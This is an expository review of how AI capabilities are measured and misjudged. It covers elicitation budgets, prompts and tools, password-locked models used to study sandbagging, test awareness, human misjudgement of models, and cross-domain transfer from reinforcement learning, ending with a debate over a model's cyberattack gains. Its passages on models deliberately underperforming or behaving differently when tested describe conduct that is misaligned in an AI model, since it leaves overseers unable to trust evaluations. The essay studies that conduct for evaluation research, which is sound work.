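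Other researchers have found clearer limits. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling one model's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought a negligible gain on the Cybench security tasks, even though the model regularly reached the limit. A single doubling doesn't rule out gains at 50 million. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed agents on open-ended tasks, where a solution can keep getting better. The agents improved quickly at first, then so slowly that independent attempts did better for the same number of tokens. Human contestants, by contrast, improved at an increasing rate.

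A tester therefore has to check whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. METR (2026) argues that if it is, a score at one level of spending is not a satisfactory measure, and it can be more useful to report how much the score rises with further spending.

### Tools, prompts and refusals

A larger budget helps an agent little if it lacks the right tools, such as the debugger that Naptime gave GPT-4 Turbo. METR recommended in its 2024 elicitation guidelines that an agent should at least be able to reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for it to read at once.

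Weak prompts cause failures that can look like a lack of ability. An agent may not know today's date or how its tools work. It may write instructions instead of doing the work because it assumes that a human will do part of the job. Some agents give up, or submit an answer without checking it, while they still have plenty of tokens left. Even irrelevant details in a prompt can affect the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

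A small amount of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can often remove a model's refusals, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite growing evidence that many methods meant to remove dangerous abilities only hide them. If a company publishes a model, or a thief steals it, other people can do that fine-tuning. The risk then depends on what the fine-tuned model can do, so a test of the original, which still refuses, underestimates it.

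Testers can't repair every failure they see, because a harness adjusted to each test task would end up containing the solutions. METR's guidelines therefore distinguish failures by how general the repair is. If a refusal or formatting error has a simple repair that would work on almost any task, the tester should make that repair during the test or count the attempt as a success. Other failures need a repair that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens. Testers can use a separate set of practice tasks to work on these failures and on those with no obvious repair. If a failure with no obvious repair then occurs in the real test, the attempt counts as a failure.

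METR also suggests two signs that a failure is easy to repair. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct it, and the model should keep making the mistake in the same direction. This seems a sensible rule, but METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

Published studies often leave out the details readers need to judge how much of a system's ability a test recorded. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about the configuration tested, unless the study describes how it elicited those capabilities.

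Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently than in ordinary use. A model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Experiments with hidden abilities

Nobody can directly observe an ordinary model's best achievable score, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do (E), and the score without it is what an unsuspecting tester would record (S). The researchers could then try to close the gap without the password and measure how much of it they closed.

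They did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and critiques of faulty code. For programming, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) learned to imitate a model with 1 billion.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds, including abilities that the team had hidden behind a different password.

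Poor demonstrations recovered less of the hidden ability. Models that learned from the often incorrect answers of a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama but stayed below their own hidden level, even with more examples. On the critiques, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which strengthens those of the model's own answers that score well. This requires only a way to recognise good answers, but the model has to produce one before training can strengthen it. If one answer in 10,000 is good, the model needs 10,000 attempts on average to produce the first. The team recovered most of the hidden performance when they could start the model off with examples that were weak but not too weak. They consider the method less reliable than fine-tuning on good demonstrations.

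*The Elicitation Game* tested methods that need fewer resources and added a stronger lock called circuit-breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes this as training the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability with either lock, but steering, which directly alters the model's internal activity, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability.

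These experiments support the inference that if an ordinary model's programming score jumps after training on a single example, the model must already have been able to program, because one example can't teach that. The inference gets weaker as the number of examples grows, because after thousands the tester can no longer tell whether training uncovered the ability or created it.

These experiments give much less guidance on how large natural gaps are, since the experimenters chose the size of the gap when they chose the weak model. A password lock is a single switch installed by training, while ordinary gaps have many causes. Fine-tuning on examples won't reveal what a model could do with a debugger or with 50 million tokens. Even for deliberate underperformance, the results may be too encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that abilities may be easier to elicit from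 password-locked models than from models that hold back for reasons of their own. Failures in these experiments are therefore more informative than successes. If steering can't recover an ability that is known to be there, testers shouldn't cite steering's failure on another model as evidence that the model is harmless.

### Is the gap shrinking?

Reinforcement learning may well have already closed much of the gap on some tasks. Companies now use it heavily to train models on work that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics. That training rewards habits like planning and checking the result, which testers used to draw out with careful prompts. A simple test on similar tasks may therefore now come close to the best achievable score, at least with a budget like the one used in training.

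Some results from McFadyen and colleagues fit this view. On all five main benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from ten separate attempts. Three of the newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Newer models also tended to gain less from repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, because they solved more tasks the first time. These patterns are tentative, since each benchmark had only six models.

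Tests with a fixed token budget appear to miss more of what newer models can do. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, mainly because they solve harder tasks and do so more consistently. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance plateaus for models from every release period, with no consistent trend in the gain per token. But it also found that the plateau now comes at a larger budget, which is enough on its own to make a fixed-budget test miss more. Suppose that each doubling of the budget adds five points until the plateau. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, a test misses 10 points if the plateau is at 10 million and 20 points if it is at 40 million.

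Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons models can use more tokens. They may be putting more effort into the same task, or they may be completing larger tasks, which also cost more when people do them. AISI's comparison with human times suggests that much of the extra budget goes on larger tasks. This partly answers the objection that this part of the gap is just a matter of price, since any system looks better if someone spends enough on it. At $10 for a typical attempt, the cost would not deter many of the people whom safety tests are designed to account for.

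The argument from reinforcement learning is also weaker for work that no program can check, such as running a small business. Companies have trained models less on such work, and agents still make mistakes there that a better harness might prevent. A cautious evaluator could assume that, with good elicitation, a model would do as well on this work as it already does on coding tasks of similar difficulty. This gives a rough upper limit on the model's ability, but someone has to judge which tasks are similarly difficult, and a model that is unusually good at one kind of work could exceed the limit.

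Eliciting a model's abilities may get harder as models improve. Greenblatt and colleagues got their best results with demonstrations from GPT-4, which was far stronger than the models they were unlocking. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations.

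## Why do evaluators misjudge tasks they have not tried?

Even a score that captured everything a model could do on a test would cover only that test's tasks. To judge what it implies about other tasks, someone has to guess the transfer gap (A − E). Experiments suggest that people make this guess much as they would about another person, and that this leads them to expect too little of a model in some cases and too much in others.

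### Judging a model from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the rule people use to revise their beliefs about how a model would answer one question after seeing it answer another. They call this rule the human generalisation function.

In an online survey, respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, on subjects including law, chemistry and logic puzzles, and the survey never named the model. It collected 18,972 of these judgements.

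For most pairs of questions chosen at random, respondents didn't change their estimate, so the team had to steer the survey towards pairs more likely to change it. The revisions people did make were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT, a small language model trained on the survey data, correctly distinguished them 81% of the time.

Wrong answers changed people's views of a model more than right ones did. For 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that someone would revise their view after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change anyone's view of whether the model could answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. Someone who judges models this way will tend to underrate one that makes conspicuous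 mistakes.

However, Vafa and colleagues mainly warn about overestimation. They combined BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the real answers of eight models. When a mistake was no worse than a missed opportunity, people's beliefs matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When mistakes were so harmful that people would use a model only if they were at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. GPT-4's right answers had made people too confident about the questions it got wrong.

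This reversal is very small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on people's confidence in answers that turn out to be wrong, and the figures imply an average confidence of slightly over 60% for both models. The team also used BERT to estimate people's beliefs from a survey about unnamed models, rather than observing anyone judge GPT-4 itself.

A smaller experiment in the same study used chemistry questions and logic puzzles to compare judgements about models with judgements about people. Respondents' confidence predicted how people would do on the next question better than it predicted how models would. The models' mistakes may have followed a less familiar pattern. That is a likelier explanation than prejudice against AI, since respondents didn't know whether a person or a model had given the answer they saw. However, only 15 people supplied the human answers.

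### Uneven abilities

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do better than average on others, so a silly mistake is evidence about a person's wider ability. Suppose half the applicants for a job in mathematics are strong and half are weak, and that strong applicants get a simple sum wrong 1% of the time and weak ones 40%. An applicant who gets it wrong then has about a 98% chance of being weak. Now suppose half of a group of language models are weak, but strong and weak models both get the sum wrong 40% of the time because of a quirk in how they process digits. A model that gets it wrong still has a 50% chance of being weak.

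*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) mentions machines that easily solve college-level mathematics but can fail to add 1+1+1+1+1+1+1. An evaluator who saw only the failed sum would expect far too little of the system, and one who saw only the college problems would expect too much.

*CogBattery* (2026) reports results for 54 models on 13 tasks used to study human thinking. The models did fairly well on stories in which a character holds a false belief, but much worse on the accompanying check questions. As questions added more layers of what one person thinks another person thinks, the models' accuracy fell less steeply than people's. But whether the models did better or worse on these questions than on control questions changed from one level to the next, so the smaller decline doesn't mean they reasoned better about other minds. Only nine of the models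 had at least 27 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may show a different pattern of results.

In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that people mistakenly assume that what is hard or easy for them is objectively hard or easy. That assumption would make it difficult to explain why computers could beat chess grandmasters while young children could beat computers at common-sense reasoning.

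Several experiments have found that people make this mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, report that people treat an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy, and its successes on tasks humans find difficult, as highly informative about its overall performance. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar tendency when people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

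Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. According to their abstract, quoted in *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, some unhelpful answers looked less like what a person would say than other equally uninformative ones. Users drew strong conclusions from the less human-like answers, and their trust and engagement fell significantly.

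A later experiment casts some doubt on how much silly mistakes matter. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

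Bids fell from an average of 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but this difference could be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams did have a larger effect on participants' answers to a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be.

Participants in this experiment saw ten attempts and a summary of the results, so they could learn where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may be comfortable with a pattern of abilities unlike a human's as long as the pattern is clear. People readily rely on calculators, for instance, which are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at language. An evaluator who has seen only one strange failure knows less than these participants did about where a system fails, and could learn more by looking at more tasks.

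The bids were also low compared with the success rates participants had seen. Someone who saw nine successes in ten and expected that rate to continue would break even at 45 cents. Participants may have been cautious with money or doubted their own prompts, so the low bids don't prove that they underrated the tool.

Most of these experiments tested members of the public, and professional evaluators may do better. *Position* (2024), a paper on claims about general AI, argues that the pressure to interpret machines in human terms affects experts too, but a direct test would require evaluators to predict results on tasks they hadn't seen.

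### When the test hides the ability

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to separate competence from performance. Firestone gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys with no apparent regard for gravity. Poor control of their hands could explain this, so researchers used a test that required only looking. They showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, which suggests that they knew unsupported objects should fall.

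The same method can confirm that a failure is real. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because he failed even without having to speak, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

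A dispute about grammar shows how changing a test's format can reverse the verdict on language models. In the sentence "The actors that the boy that the farmers know admires are tall", the verb "are" must agree with "actors", although two other nouns and two other verbs come in between. Millière and Rathkopf report that Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models on similar nested sentences.

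However, the comparison was uneven, because the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no guidance on the task. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt to make up for this, language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human participants had faced. This result removed most of the grounds for concluding from the first study that models were worse than people at this kind of grammar.

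Hu and Frank, in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), call such obstacles auxiliary demands. The question about "every child have studied" contained one, because judging a sentence explicitly is a separate skill from tracking its grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the same problem in a false-belief test, where a model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right ending a higher probability than a wrong one.

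Evaluators can't always tell which of a task's demands are auxiliary to the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on letter puzzles, such as what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell found that performance fell when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do unreliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

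Someone predicting performance in a new setting needs to know whether the same obstacle will be there. A failure caused by poor counting is a bad guide to what a model will do with a Python interpreter, but it may be a good guide if the model won't have one, whatever the failure shows about analogy. Evaluators can settle whether an obstacle caused a failure by removing it and testing again, as the researchers did with Nim. Without that test, someone defending the model could find an excuse for every failure.

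Evaluators can also be too quick to dismiss a success. Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks a general ability if it solves a problem differently from people. A model that has memorised a table of sums and one that has learned an unfamiliar general method for addition both add differently from people. Evaluators can tell them apart by testing them on new sums, which only the second model will get right. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a related bias, anthropofabulation, in which evaluators judge machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

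### Old results read as new ones

People who rely on published studies have a further problem, because many of those studies tested models already behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* reports an audit of how common this is. The auditors searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of the 112,303 papers they found, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law, education or programming.

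The auditors compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available when the test took place. They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a single score combining many benchmarks, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Across the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points with each year of publication.

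The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the auditors could analyse gave the date of the test, so for the others they assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52. Those studies may have been done more carefully than most, but the headline figure could still be considerably too high.

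Many papers also leave out how the researchers set up the model. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Among papers on models that could use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to them. Yet the auditors estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI as a whole, and the odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% a year.

In a hypothetical example, a study tests GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract may apply that conclusion to a much stronger, newer system. The doctor would then underestimate the newer system both because the study did not elicit everything the older model could do and because the newer model is more capable.

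The audit doesn't establish how often this misleads readers, because it didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models. Those models might also fail some of the tasks. A single index also hides uneven abilities, and a model specialised in one narrow field can score low and still be very good in that field.

### Reasons to expect too much

Fluent language can also lead people to overrate AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a system's language is fluent and fitting, it is hard not to credit the system with human qualities. People usually need some understanding of a subject to write clearly about it, so a reader may expect a model that explains a procedure well to be able to carry it out. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not measure how large the effect is.

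The words researchers use for their tests can add to the problem. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) calls terms such as "reading" and "understanding" wishful mnemonics when researchers apply them to machines. High scores on question-answering benchmarks led to headlines that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although machines could pass many of them using statistical shortcuts. The paper argues that such language can unconsciously influence experts as well as the public.

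Experiments have found overestimation too. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* tended to overestimate an AI's performance relative to their own. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate but twice as confident. It also cites experiments from 2015 in which people turned against algorithmic forecasters after seeing them perform, even when the algorithm had done better than a human forecaster. The same person could therefore trust a system too much before seeing it fail and too little afterwards.

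### Imagination and incentives

Two further explanations are plausible, but there is much less evidence for them. The first is that testers mostly think of methods a human would use. A tester checking whether an agent could break into a network will naturally list the steps a human attacker would take and test for those. *Position* notes that people often fall back on their own experience to explain a technology they can't see inside. A tester who does this may miss an approach that would be tedious or strange for a person but easy for a model, such as trying thousands of small variations.

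CyberSecEval 2 overlooked one such route, in which a single unexpected character could crash some of its programs. The oversight raised the models' scores, so failing to foresee a route doesn't always make a system look weaker. One case can't establish how common the problem is. Testers could measure it by listing every route they expect before a test, then counting how many successful attempts used a different one.

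The second explanation is that evaluators have reasons to prefer some results. Developers gain customers when their models look capable, but evidence of a dangerous ability can bring delays and regulation. Critics of AI get attention by publicising models' absurd mistakes, which are easy to understand and share. Safety groups may find it easier to raise money and influence policy when the danger looks large, although false alarms damage their credibility. Academics may save money by testing older models, and may attract more readers by writing about "AI" than by writing about one version of one product. *Frontier Lag* leaves open whether researchers write abstracts about "AI" in general out of habit, out of genuine belief or to get attention.

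These motives could affect which tests people run and how they describe the results, but having a motive doesn't show that anyone acted on it. The auditors tested a related suspicion, that papers with negative conclusions about AI use weaker models, and found no sign of it. The gap to the frontier was 0.29 points smaller in negative papers than in positive ones, with a confidence interval from 0.79 points smaller to 0.20 points larger. The comparison covers only the choice of model, so it wouldn't detect a critic who tested the latest model with a careless prompt, or a developer who spent weeks perfecting a prompt.

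## How do abilities carry over to tasks nobody trained for?

Evaluators could estimate the transfer gap (A − E) better if they knew why training on one kind of task changes performance on another. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one can operate at once. The simplest is that different tasks share skills. A model that learns to track variables in a program might also get better at tracking the parties in a contract.

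### Code in the training text

Researchers test this idea with ablations, in which they train otherwise similar models with and without some ingredient. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues varied the code in the text from which models first learn to predict the next token. Models trained on ordinary text plus code scored up to 8.2% higher on reasoning in ordinary language, and up to 4.2% higher on world knowledge, than models trained on ordinary text alone.

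*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) reports more mixed results. A higher share of code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks whose answers have a strict structure, but it could hurt performance on tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. One reason may be that, on a fixed training budget, adding code leaves less room for other text. Both studies used models far smaller than today's commercial ones. Developers now routinely include code, so researchers have more recently studied whether later training on code and mathematics carries over to other fields.

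### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Experiments on this question compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they measure the effect of changing the system (A′ − A) rather than a transfer gap. They still help evaluators by showing which abilities tend to improve together.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most models' gains in mathematics did not carry over to other fields. The training method was the best predictor of whether they did. To isolate its effect, the team trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, while the other was rewarded for each correct answer (reinforcement learning). Reinforcement learning raised the score on a programming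 test from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment with the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained both on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after mathematics | Qwen after mathematics and code | Gemma before | Gemma after mathematics |
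|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (use of software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

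Training on the same mathematics problems improved Qwen's planning and worsened its tool use, but had the opposite effects on Gemma. An evaluator who knew only the training data could not have predicted the direction of these changes.

Some of the apparent transfer is probably better elicitation. A model fresh from pretraining often doesn't answer in the form that a grader requires, and training on any subject can fix that. Before training, Huan and colleagues recorded a score of 10.7% on ACPBench for the Qwen model, while the later study recorded 54.3% for the same model. After training, the scores were almost equal, at 65.4% and 66.1%, so the gain was 55 points in one study and 12 in the other.

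Drops in score can mislead in the same way. In the 2026 study, a copy of Qwen trained by imitation fell from 42.2% to exactly zero on one science test, but rose from 42.4% to 56.1% on another, GPQA-Diamond. The model can hardly have lost all its scientific knowledge, so a problem with the format of its answers seems a more likely explanation for the zero.

Two other studies tried to explain which fields benefit. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models before and after further training. Accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields that the training covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. The team then trained three copies of a small model on mathematics, code, and questions that require specialist knowledge. Training on mathematics or code improved performance on the other, but not in law, finance or medicine. Hu and colleagues attribute this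 to a difference in reasoning, since mathematics and code follow definite logical steps while legal questions need interpretation.

For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models separately on each of six fields, using 3,000 problems per field. The models readily improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other fields, but they improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output only after training on those tasks. The researchers' explanation is that models see a great deal of mathematics, code and science during pretraining, so later training in another field can draw out what they already know.

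Neither explanation fits both sets of results. If Hu and colleagues were right, mathematics training should have improved performance on logic puzzles, which follow definite steps. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), it even made the largest models worse at one such puzzle. If familiarity were the explanation, performance should have improved in law and medicine, since the web contains plenty of text about both. However, Hu and colleagues' own experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which may have learned too little law for any further training to make use of.

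The evidence is strongest for transfer between mathematics and programming. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), two small models trained on mathematics held steady or improved slightly on programming and general reasoning. In other fields, results depend heavily on the model and the test. Commercial developers train much larger models on many subjects at once, so these experiments may understate how far commercial models generalise.

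### New strategies or old ones?

Reinforcement learning could teach a model a new way to solve problems, or make it more likely to use a method it already had. Researchers try to tell these apart by allowing many attempts at each problem. If the model solves a problem even once in 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning, the training didn't create the ability to solve it.

On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, mathematics training raised Qwen's success with one attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model solved 27 of the 30 problems (90%) and the trained one solved 25 (83.3%). On BoxNet, by contrast, a task that the untrained model rarely solved, training raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

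*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* explains both results with a mathematical model in which a system first chooses a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Suppose that training on one problem multiplies the odds of choosing strategy 1 over strategy 2 by k. On a new problem whose similarity to the first is c, the odds change by

new odds = old odds × kᶜ

If k is 16 and c is 0.5, the odds on the new problem rise fourfold. A system that would have chosen strategy 1 on 20% of attempts (odds of 1 to 4) now chooses it on 50%. That helps if strategy 1 works on the new problem. If only strategy 2 works, the chance of choosing a working strategy falls from 80% to 50%. The same process can therefore produce both transfer and forgetting.

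To check this account, the team sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by the method used. After training, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the account. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in any of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Those methods may be new, or the untrained model may just use them rarely. A method that a model uses 3% of the time has a 61% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

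The mathematical model also can't show whether training creates new strategies, because it assumes a fixed list of them from the start. Even if training never creates new ones, rare strategies still deserve evaluators' attention. A test with a few attempts will probably miss an ability that appears once in a hundred, and later training in a related field could make that ability common.

### Examples in the prompt

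A model can also learn a task from material in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In Lampinen's experiment with nested sentences, a few examples in the prompt were enough to bring models up to human performance.

A harder case is translation into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Google's technical report *Gemini 1.5* (2024) describes giving the model a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. The model then translated from English about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues found that almost all of the book's benefit came from its example sentences rather than its explanations of the grammar.

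Someone who tested the model on Kalamang without the book would have found almost no ability. To predict performance in a new setting, an evaluator therefore has to consider what information the system will have there, including any documents it could look up.

### Combining known steps

A task can be new to a model even when the model knows every step. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) with invented functions that altered strings of letters. They first taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two functions in a row. The model learned to handle pairs it hadn't practised and longer chains than any in its training. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task if the model already knew that task's basic steps.

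Models do much less well at combining skills if they have only practised them separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues trained models on separate mathematical skills and then set problems that combined two of them. The training helped with harder problems of a familiar kind, but brought only limited gains on the combined ones. Combining steps seems to be a skill that needs practice. Agents trained on long software projects get a lot of this practice, so an evaluator who tests each step of a dangerous task separately shouldn't assume that such an agent will fail to combine them.

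### Trial and error

The mechanisms so far rely on what a model has already learned or what someone puts in the prompt. An agent that gets feedback from the environment on whether its attempts worked can also discover things that were in neither its training nor its instructions. In Naptime, a debugger gave GPT-4 Turbo this kind of feedback.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a similar process at a larger scale. The agent reads a program, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and revises its guess. Software that detects memory errors confirms whether a flaw is real. In about a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD, Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and produced several dozen other findings. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total. The one that found the old flaw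 cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Reliable feedback makes a low success rate much more useful. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success and the agent can recognise a success, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one in a hundred attempts. Without such a check, someone has to pick out the good answers, which average two in a hundred. Evaluators should therefore expect more from agents in settings where a wrong guess has minor consequences and is easy to detect than where it has serious consequences or is hard to detect.

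Exploring an unfamiliar environment may itself be a skill that transfers. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others, some of which required different knowledge and allowed different actions. Most agents improved in the new environments, though they did clearly better in the one where they had trained, and some got worse. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training carries over best from environments that give the agent rich information about their current state and require complex planning. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) proposes training models on general tasks with the relevant material placed in a computer environment, so that they must learn to look for it.

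### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was far better at attacking software than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave both models flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for working attacks. Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

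According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack programs. They write that the capabilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." The model's other results give this explanation some support. Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks in the system card, the document that describes a model's tests. The experiments on reinforcement learning also make the explanation credible, because attacking a program uses many of the same skills as writing and repairing one.

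The rival explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on cyberattack tasks. These tasks suit the method well because a program can check whether an attack worked, and there is plenty of public software to practise on. Anthropic already had the tools to train agents on software work, and it had experience building cyberattack exercises for its safety tests. The model also improved much more in security than in most other fields, and sharp rises in a single ability usually come from training aimed at it. But this evidence is all circumstantial, and the explanation conflicts with a direct statement from people who know how Anthropic trained the model.

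The size of the jump matters because an isolated spike would be evidence of targeted training. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The benchmarks mostly measure how well models exploit known flaws.

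Epoch AI says it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding software flaws. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

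A model can get much better at exploitation without targeted training. If an attack takes ten steps and a model has a 60% chance of completing each one, it will complete the whole attack 0.6% of the time. If general improvements raise that chance to 90%, it will complete the whole attack 35% of the time. On a one-step task, the same improvement would raise its success rate only from 60% to 90%. Epoch AI's index also can't show whether security improved more than programming in general, because it compares security scores only with earlier security scores.

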